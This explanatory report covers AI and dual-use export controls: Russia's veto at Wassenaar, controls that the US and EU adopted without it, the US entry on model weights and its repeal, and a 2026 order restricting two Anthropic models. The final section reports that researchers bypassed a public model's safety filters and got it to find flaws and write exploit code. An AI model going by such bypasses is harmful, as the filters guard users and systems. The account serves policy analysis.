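Better licensing data would help settle the matter. If governments published the product, customer and outcome of each application, researchers could check whether the customers behind the 13 refusals of 2017 went without spyware or bought it elsewhere. They could then compare infections by European and Israeli products before and after 2015, allowing for laboratories' improved ability to detect them. A fall in infections by European products with no matching rise for Israeli ones would support the defenders, while evidence that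 customers had only changed supplier would support the critics.

If the Munich court convicts the managers, it will have accepted that prosecutors can prove an intangible export through a front company in another member state. If it acquits them because nobody can prove who sent the software, other vendors will have less reason to fear prosecution.

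## Russia's veto and the controls adopted without it

Russia accepted the intrusion software entries in 2013 and the amendments to them in 2016 and 2017. The trouble with those entries came from poor definitions, written by governments that broadly agreed on the aim. Russia began blocking new entries after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, as a result of the breakdown in relations that followed. Security researchers could help repair the 2013 text by joining the talks, but good drafting will not overcome the veto of a member that opposes an entry on principle.

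### What Russia has blocked and what it has let through

The Wassenaar members do not publish their negotiations, so outsiders rely mostly on what other governments report. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says only that Russia was "reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies. It cites February 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee by Kevin Wolf, who had left government by then.

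Later accounts are firmer about Russia's role. In September 2025, the European Commission blamed "the behaviour of Russia" for how few changes the regimes had agreed in 2024, in the explanatory text to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025, reports that the members failed to agree on several additions because of a Russian veto.

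The types of technology Russia blocked are better documented than the individual proposals. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) summarises a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, which found that the EU had added to its own list technologies that Russia had blocked. The additions include quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips, coatings for high temperatures and industrial 3D printers. The same summary lists peptide synthesisers, which build short chains of amino acids, but Russia had not blocked these. The EU numbered their entry in the series it uses for the Australia Group, a regime on chemical and biological weapons to which Russia does not belong. None of the additions is a hacking tool or an AI model.

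Meanwhile, the members kept making smaller changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The 2022 plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, so Russia may not have been the only reason for the modest result. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) both reported that members had updated the lists.

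The 2024 changes reached EU law a year later. Outside the new emerging-technology series, the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) includes revised limits for oscilloscopes and laser diodes, along with dozens of editorial corrections. The EU also made a small revision that could matter for AI, adding "algorithms" to the examples of technical data in its definition of technology, apparently as one of the agreed changes. This doesn't settle how to classify model weights, because an algorithm is a procedure and weights are numbers.

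The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 followed the same pattern. The members revised controls on lasers, cameras and similar items, dropped controls on some underwater vision and lighting systems, and updated their advice on how companies should organise compliance. The chair's statement does not mention quantum computers, chipmaking equipment or AI. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the Wassenaar Arrangement scheduled its next plenary for December 2026, to coincide with its thirtieth anniversary. The members had published no outcome by 5 December.

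Russia could have vetoed all of these changes but didn't. It seems to want the Arrangement to keep working without adding important controls that go against its interests.

### Montenegro and the other applicants

Admitting a new member also requires consensus. Montenegro, a NATO member that hopes to join the EU, began trying to join the Arrangement about ten years ago, and its government believes it has met every formal condition. According to a government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), Russia has been obstructing new members "for some time", and the outcome depends particularly on Russia's position. The Russian embassy did not answer a journalist's questions about this.

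The accusation comes from Montenegro, the disappointed applicant, but it is plausible because the country's relations with Russia had been tense for more than a decade, largely over its move into NATO. The dispute over Montenegro may therefore predate the blocking of new controls and have a different cause. In Albania's case, the European Commission reported that one participating state had blocked accession, but did not name it. A military analyst interviewed for the same article said that Serbia, which has much better relations with Moscow, was also waiting to join.

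Montenegrin law already refers to the Wassenaar lists, so exclusion affects Montenegro less than it might seem. But Montenegro cannot vote on changes to those lists or access the information that members exchange.

### Why the others can't expel Russia

Members can remove a state only by consensus, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. At a January 2024 meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a US-EU forum, officials considered excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), which summarises an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS saw no prospect that Russia would leave voluntarily.

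Russia has good reasons to stay in the Arrangement. According to CSIS, membership gives it international status, a way to ensure that the Arrangement "is not directed against it", and a veto over proposals that would harm its economy or security. Russia also sees what other members report, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US research group, writes that it has tended to treat these exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence. For example, Moscow would learn from a list of refused sales which buyers Western governments distrust.

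The other members get some information about Russian exports in return, though the center's researchers found that membership had not made Russia more careful about selling to unstable regions.

Dissatisfied members could leave and start again, as COCOM's members did in the 1990s. SIPRI's 2024 yearbook noted proposals for a fifth regime alongside the four existing ones. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* raised the question of whether one new body would work better than several small ones for particular sectors, with AI systems and spyware among its concerns. But those who left would have to rebuild the information exchange and persuade countries such as India, Mexico and South Africa to follow them. Many national laws also refer to the Wassenaar lists by name. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes during 2025, and took this as a sign that many states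 still value them.

Governments that wanted new controls therefore stayed in the Arrangement but adopted the controls outside it, an approach that became known as "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes the national controls of 2024 as an early step toward a new regime, which would still need the participants to agree on a strategy.

### The US rule of September 2024

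The clearest example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which took effect when it was published on 6 September 2024. It covers quantum computers and their parts and materials, some chipmaking equipment and know-how, and industrial 3D printing. BIS said the relevant regime had "not yet" adopted these controls, and described them as the result of long discussions with international partners.

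By default, the rule requires a licence for exports to every country, including allies. BIS created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets American companies export an item without a licence to countries that have adopted an equivalent control on it.

Suppose a company in Colorado wants to sell a cooling system for quantum computers:

| Where the buyer is | How BIS treats the sale |
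|---|---|
| A country on the exception's list for that item | No licence needed |
| Another country in a BIS group that takes in most Wassenaar members, but not Russia | Licence needed, and BIS presumes approval |
| Brazil | Licence needed, and BIS decides case by case |
| China | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |

For Brazil, BIS would consider whether the sale might strengthen the military of a country of concern or destabilise the region.

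This gives other governments a reason to join, because once a country adopts the control, its laboratories and companies can buy the American product without waiting for a licence. BIS keeps the table of eligible countries and items on its website and can add to it as more governments adopt the controls. According to *Qualms About Quantum*, an analysis by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, the first countries to qualify were close allies in Western Europe, plus Australia and Japan.

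BIS also treated foreign staff more leniently than it had in its 2015 proposal on hacking tools, which contained no exception to the deemed-export rule. Under the 2024 rule, most foreign employees who already had access to the newly controlled technology could keep that access. A general licence lets American employers share quantum know-how with nationals of countries such as China, provided they report on it every year. BIS was stricter about know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. Existing employees from those countries could continue working with this know-how, but employers would need a licence to share it with new recruits from the same countries.

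BIS issued the rule quickly because it didn't invite public comments first, the step that had stopped its hacking-tool proposal. It invited them after the controls were in force, with a deadline in November, and gave exporters of quantum items to most Wassenaar members 60 days before they had to comply. Export officials had probably learned a lot about these products from the companies that make them. The same method would be riskier for a product with thousands of scattered users, since BIS learned from the 2015 comments how its hacking-tool proposal would affect security researchers.

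The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to try to get items controlled this way onto the Wassenaar list, and BIS promised to do so. The other members could therefore adopt the American entries later, if Russia agrees.

### How the EU listed what no regime had adopted

The EU faced a legal constraint that the United States did not. The Commission can amend the EU's common control list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation, without new legislation, but Article 17 ties those changes to obligations and commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes. When Russia vetoed a change at Wassenaar, the Commission therefore could not use this power to add it to the EU list. The Commission concluded in its white paper that the EU could not adopt uniform controls of its own, except on cyber-surveillance tools.

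Individual EU states had more freedom because Article 9 lets them control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Several did so in the first half of 2023. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the states with national lists of emerging technologies, and notes that the lists can differ in language, legal form and coverage. The Commission publishes the lists together, and Article 10 allows any member state to apply an entry from another state's list to its own exporters.

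That step is optional, which leaves a gap. Suppose France controls a chip-inspection machine and another EU state does not. A French company can usually ship the machine to a customer in that state without a licence, and the customer can then export it to a buyer whom France would have refused. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, warning of these "risky loopholes".

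He was welcoming a decision ministers had taken on 30 May 2024. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), they asked the Commission to study whether it could use Article 17 to temporarily add items on which member states had accepted commitments as members of the regimes. They rejected ordinary legislation as unsuitable for this purpose. They also insisted that national controls remained for each state to decide.

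The answer came a year later and depended on the wording of Article 17, which refers to commitments that states accept as members of a regime and does not expressly require the regime itself to have adopted the item. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated this as enough and adopted the new list on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and neither stopped it. The list appeared in the EU's official journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The Financial Times, cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*,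 reported that this was the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted in this way without international consensus.

Many of the new European entries match the American ones almost digit for digit:

| Item | US entry, 2024 | EU entry, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 |
| Very low temperature cooling systems | 3A904 | 3A504 |
| Equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures | 3B904 | 3B504 |
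| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | 3E905 | 3E505 |
| Industrial 3D printers | 2B910 | 2B510 |

The governments appear to have worked from common drafts, since they used the same numbering, and SIPRI confirms that states adopted items that members had proposed and discussed within the Arrangement. The technical work remained useful despite the veto because experts from many countries had already debated the descriptions of the items, and governments that had not taken part could copy the result.

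The EU's legal argument is clever but open to challenge. Cyprus is in the EU but not in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it cannot have accepted anything as a Wassenaar member. An exporter might also argue that a commitment counts under Article 17 only if the regime has agreed to it. Ministers had asked about adding items temporarily, but the Commission's regulation has no end date.

The Commission has nevertheless repeated the method. On 14 September 2026 it announced another update, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update combines decisions that three regimes took in 2025 with more commitments that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement. It adds equipment for making and inspecting the patterned masks used in advanced chip production, machines for cleaning single wafers, and more types of advanced computing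 chip. The update took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by AEB, which sells export compliance software.

In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission asked in July to keep its power to amend the EU control list for another five years. It gave the commitments outside the agreed Wassenaar list as one reason it had used that power.

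The UK government also laid regulations before Parliament on 3 November 2026. They add the changes agreed in the regimes in 2025, along with controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The official notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), attributes those controls to the UK's "wider international commitments" and gives 1 December as the planned start date.

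### What a willing group gains and loses

The main gain is that a government can act without Russia's consent. It is harder to judge whether this is also faster. The EU controls applied less than six months after member states told the Commission about their commitments in May 2025, whereas the EU had taken almost 13 months to apply the 2013 Wassenaar entries. But the first national lists had appeared in 2023, and the EU's common list came 14 months after the American rule. Much of that time went on finding a legal basis. The 2026 update was easier because the Commission already had one.

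The EU still needed unanimity. The Commission relied in 2025 on a commitment from all 27 member states, so a single government could probably have held up the common list, much as Russia holds up the Wassenaar list. Agreement is more likely in the EU because its 27 members have closer interests than Wassenaar's 42. The United States is less constrained because its exception is available to each country separately, so one country's refusal does not prevent the others from taking part.

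A willing group can also include the countries that matter most for a product. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of some of the machines that print circuits onto chips, so a control on those machines can achieve much only if the Netherlands takes part. The partnership can still be uneven. ASML had cooperated with American restrictions on sales to China in 2019 and January 2023. That October, the United States unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of ASML's equipment, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission concluded that individual member states were exposed to this kind of pressure without a common position.

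The control lists still differ after the EU's updates. In 2025 the EU added an entry for powders of certain heat-resistant metals and complex alloys, which had no counterpart among the new American entries of 2024. EU states can still add their own items, and more than half have some controls beyond the common list. The Commission published a new compilation of these national controls in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). An exporter with factories in several countries has to check each list separately.

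Uneven lists are also harder to correct. When the Wassenaar members added the exemptions for bug reports in 2017, they made a single change to the text that all of them were supposed to apply. The governments that now copy each other's entries have no shared list, so if a definition turned out to cover harmless work, each would have to amend its own version. A researcher sending information from one country to another would have to wait for both to do so.

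Information about refusals is another weak point. Wassenaar members must tell each other when they approve an export that another member has refused, but only for items on the agreed list. To qualify for the American exception, a country must have an equivalent control, but it does not have to report whom it refuses. EU governments share licensing information through their own electronic system, which does not include the United States or Japan. Allied officials can telephone each other, but without a routine exchange, a buyer whom Japan has refused may find a supplier in Italy whose licensing office does not know about the refusal.

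Other countries also have less reason to adopt the new controls. Russia's membership gave some credibility to the Wassenaar Arrangement's claim that it is not directed against any state. Non-members that copied its list, such as Israel and Singapore, may be slower to copy a list that a group of American allies drew up, especially when doing so damages their trade with China. Countries that follow the EU's list, such as North Macedonia, will encounter the new entries when they next update their own lists.

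China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the group of countries adopting controls without Russia's agreement. Many of the new controls target China. In December 2022 it requested consultations at the World Trade Organization over the American restrictions on advanced chips, and during 2023 it introduced export controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and some drones. China's absence matters least for products whose few capable suppliers are all in allied countries, such as ASML's most advanced machines. Where Chinese companies can make the product, a refused buyer can turn to them instead. Any coalition to control AI weights would face the same problem.

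## The US control on AI model weights, 2025–2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS acted without waiting for Wassenaar, as it had when it controlled quantum computers four months earlier. Much of the rule limits exports of chips used to train AI. It also added entry 4E091, which *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes as the first export control entry for model weights. BIS again issued the rule without a public proposal and asked for comments afterwards. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

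### Why BIS chose the weights

In February 2024, US intelligence agencies warned that AI models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out mass surveillance and support "powerful offensive cyber operations". BIS cited this warning in the rule and added that people who held a model's weights could develop AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. Hacking was only one of the reasons BIS gave for the rule, and it discussed chemical and biological weapons in more detail.

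BIS pointed out that anyone who has a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, and it feared that a single leak would be permanent. Outsiders need thousands of advanced chips to train their own models. BIS therefore controlled the weights as well as the chips, because a country that obtained the weights could skip the training.

### Counting operations

Entry 4E091 covers the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The entry includes a method for estimating the total. A simple model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition when it processes a piece of training data. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another four operations per weight. A model with N weights and D pieces of training data therefore needs about 6 × N × D operations.

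For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so N is the number active per token. Training a model with 1 trillion active weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20 per cent over the threshold.

According to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the entry's terms, but it expected the most advanced models to meet them soon. It saw no point in a lower threshold, because developers already stored less heavily trained models around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones.

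The figure is easy to check because developers set a computing budget before they start, and training on this scale leaves other evidence. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second can together perform 2 × 10^19 a second, so they would take 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks, to train the model above. An official could compare a developer's figure with its chip purchases, cloud bills or electricity use, without judging what the developer intended.

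BIS also made it harder to lower the count by training a small model on text written by a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with relatively little computing. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that text. Unless the large model was public, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses a fifth of them on text from its own unpublished 1.2 × 10^26 model. The new model would count as at least 1.7 × 10^26. The rule works well when one company owns both models, but a developer who obtained the text through a competitor's service might not know how much computing the competitor had used.

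### Training cost and cyber ability

BIS called the amount of computing a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that, for a given architecture, more computing generally produces a better model. This research concerns performance in general and does not show how good a model is at hacking, as some invented examples illustrate:

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations | Over the threshold? |
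|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same model with half the data | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Specialist in code and exploits | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Weather forecasting model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

4E091 would require a licence to export the weather model, which cannot write code, but not to export the specialist, which might be the best of the four at breaking into computers.

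The link between training compute and a model's ability also weakens over time. BIS acknowledged that unpublished improvements in training methods let companies get more ability from the same compute. If a dangerous skill takes 10^26 operations to produce one year and 3 × 10^25 a few years later, a threshold fixed at 10^26 will miss the later models. A model's success in attacking a network also depends on its tools and on how long it can run, and neither affects the number of operations used in training. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

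### The exemptions for open models

Entry 4E091 applied only to closed models, because BIS kept the usual exclusion for published material. The agency judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now", partly because small research groups use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

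BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model, since nobody would have a reason to steal one when a better model was free. To use this exemption, an exporter had to identify the most capable open model, as measured by a range of widely used benchmarks, and determine how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt. If that number was 3 × 10^26, the threshold in effect tripled. BIS specified that the number should not fall as training methods improved.

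This allowed the threshold to rise with the market, whereas Wassenaar members have to agree on each new figure. But a foreign developer could also loosen the American control by publishing a strong model. Because the benchmarks were general, an open model that scored well but was poor at hacking might exempt closed models that were much better at it. The estimate was also harder to make than a count of operations. Companies could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. They could also ask BIS to classify a model for them.

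A company could also download published weights, train them further and keep the result secret. BIS controlled the new model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a higher figure once strong enough open models existed. A company could therefore train a model with 1 trillion active weights on more than 4 trillion extra tokens, all of them code and exploits, without the new model being controlled.

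### Who could receive the weights

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, but a licence exception covered companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU countries. BIS would presume refusal of licence applications for customers based anywhere else, even in Wassenaar members such as Poland and India. In its 2024 rule on quantum computers, BIS had presumed approval for most Wassenaar members.

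A security company in Warsaw could still have used an American model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted access. It could also have downloaded the weights if the developer had published them. But it would probably not have got a licence for a private copy, even though that is the least risky way to share the weights.

Companies that used the exception had to store the weights securely. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the regulations in an online archive of AI policy documents, includes the detailed conditions. A company had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If the whole file could leak through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-tested interface. For a two-terabyte file, that speed is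 about 127 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Theft is a serious risk for weights, but few of the older controls on hacking tools dealt with it.

BIS was less strict about foreign staff. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American AI company could work with controlled weights without a deemed-export licence, as could permanent staff at companies based in the partner countries.

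The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the model met the terms of 4E091 and a foreign data centre had trained it on advanced chips subject to US export rules. For example, a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates that trained such a model on American-designed chips would have needed a US licence to send the unpublished weights to an Indian customer, and BIS would have presumed refusal. BIS argued that the weights were just as dangerous wherever the training took place. The approach depended on American influence over the chip supply, since a developer who used only chips outside US jurisdiction would not have needed a licence.

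### Two ways to draft a control

In the US control list, 4E091 comes directly after the entry that covers technology for developing intrusion software. Their drafters took almost opposite approaches.

| | Intrusion software entries | 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | What someone designed or modified a product to do | How many operations the training took |
| Evidence needed | A judgment about design and purpose | Training records |
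| Harmless items covered | Tools for authorised security testing | Large models with no use in hacking |
| Dangerous items missed | Cheap spyware on open sale | Small or efficient models that are good at hacking |
| Exemption for defenders | Bug reports and incident response, for technology | None |

The 2013 drafters tried to describe the software they feared and spent years arguing over the wording. BIS avoided that argument in 2025 by using training compute, a measure that experts could agree on but that is only loosely related to a model's usefulness for cyberattacks. An official applying 4E091 would have had little trouble deciding whether a model exceeded the basic threshold, but could not have told from that alone whether the model could write an exploit.

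The control on model weights also affected far fewer people than the control on intrusion software, because only a handful of organisations could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, whereas a researcher can write an exploit on a laptop. BIS expected about 800 additional filings from the whole rule, including the controls on chips.

The lack of an exemption for defenders mattered less than it would have for hacking tools, because a foreign company could use a hosted model to find flaws in its own software. But some defenders might still want the weights. For example, a national computer emergency response team might not want to send details of unrepaired flaws to an American company's servers. If its country was not on the partner list, the team would have faced a presumption of denial, even for defensive work.

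### Supporters and critics

The officials who issued the rule presented it as a way to share AI with partners while keeping it from adversaries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said it would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would protect national security without stifling innovation. The exceptions support part of their case, since the new weights control did not cover most existing models or any hosted access. But the rule excluded many countries, which made it harder to say that it shared AI's benefits broadly.

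Critics disagreed about whether the weights control was too strict or too weak. In his comment on the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, called the regulation "misguided" and singled out the 10^26 threshold. *The open weight paradox* complained that BIS had tried to control weights and "then exempted most of them". The essay also noted that going further would be difficult, because nobody can recall published weights and US courts have treated code as protected speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised the same constitutional problem against the 2015 proposal on hacking tools.

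The essay is right that the exclusion for published weights left a large gap, but BIS could reasonably answer in January 2025 that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so controlling closed weights could still protect the most advanced models. That answer would fail if open models reached a dangerous level of cyber ability, because the rule would then also exempt closed models of similar general ability.

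By mid-May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had 67 public comments on record, compared with 264 on the hacking-tool proposal ten years earlier. There may have been fewer comments partly because few organisations trained large models. Some companies may also have taken their objections directly to the new administration.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. The department promised a replacement and told its staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. These complaints concerned the rule as a whole, including its limits on how many chips each country could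 buy, so they are little help in judging whether 4E091 was a good control on weights.

The entry remained in the law after the announcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement in response to a request for a legal opinion. In its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO found that the rescission was still only a plan and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

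GAO found, however, that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, so the Commerce Department had to submit it to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it could take effect. The department argued that it had merely told the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO replied that the decision was final, applied to every exporter and changed their obligations in practice. The finding did not lead BIS to begin enforcement. For a year and a half, a company that exported controlled weights without a licence was relying on a press release for assurance that BIS would not enforce the rule.

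In June 2026, the US government issued an export order on two named models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the unenforced entry was still in the regulations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the control on model weights with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published and in force on 19 November 2026. BIS stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and rescinded the regulations that implemented it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists 4E091, the entry on model weights, among the provisions removed. BIS kept some of the 2025 changes on chips, including an exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its rules on certain foreign-made chips. The entry on weights had lasted 22 months, but nobody ever had to apply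 for a licence under it, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

In the new rule, BIS uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". BIS attributes this in a footnote to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The change affects only the wording and does not introduce a test for unusually capable models.

When BIS rescinded the 2025 rule, it also dropped a warning to American cloud companies that, by training large models for customers, they might be helping them export controlled weights illegally. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the warning had restricted the training of Chinese companies' models on rented American computers, and that the rescission appeared to remove this restriction. The 2026 replacement rule deals with computing power. Under it, an exporter needs a licence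 to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

BIS still cites cyberattack as a reason for control, saying that access to AI computing could support "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", among other threats. But its new licence requirements cover the chips that train and run a model. With 4E091 gone, the US list no longer has an entry written for model weights.

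## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS was still declining to enforce its entry on model weights in June 2026, and the Commerce Department instead used an is-informed letter to restrict two AI models. In such a letter, the government privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June, and Anthropic then needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days and ended in a deal, and no court ruled on whether the government had the power to issue it.

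### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block requests for help with hacking and many harmless requests that resemble them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 therefore kept those abilities from the general public.

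The government knew about the release. On 2 June, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show new models to officials up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

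Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately, with a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, was also affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

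Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 American organisations regained access, but the government did not publish their names. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had the stronger safeguards, perhaps because officials trusted user vetting more than the filters. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

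### What the two sides dispute

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller explanation from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same article reported that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

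Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence, and it described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and already known. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

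Anthropic ran those tests on its own behalf, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who had advised the US delegation in the Wassenaar renegotiation, read the Amazon report at the company's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the flaws in the test were either publicly known or planted by the researchers, and that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If she was right, nearly everyone else who took a side relied on one party's description of it.

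The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without explaining the problem, and that the company never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if the company was willing to fix the model but not to take it down on 90 minutes' notice.

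The government may have had other motives. Some reporting suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company. Others suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order.

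The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but if Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, the government's own testers were less alarmed than Sacks.

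### The two legal grounds

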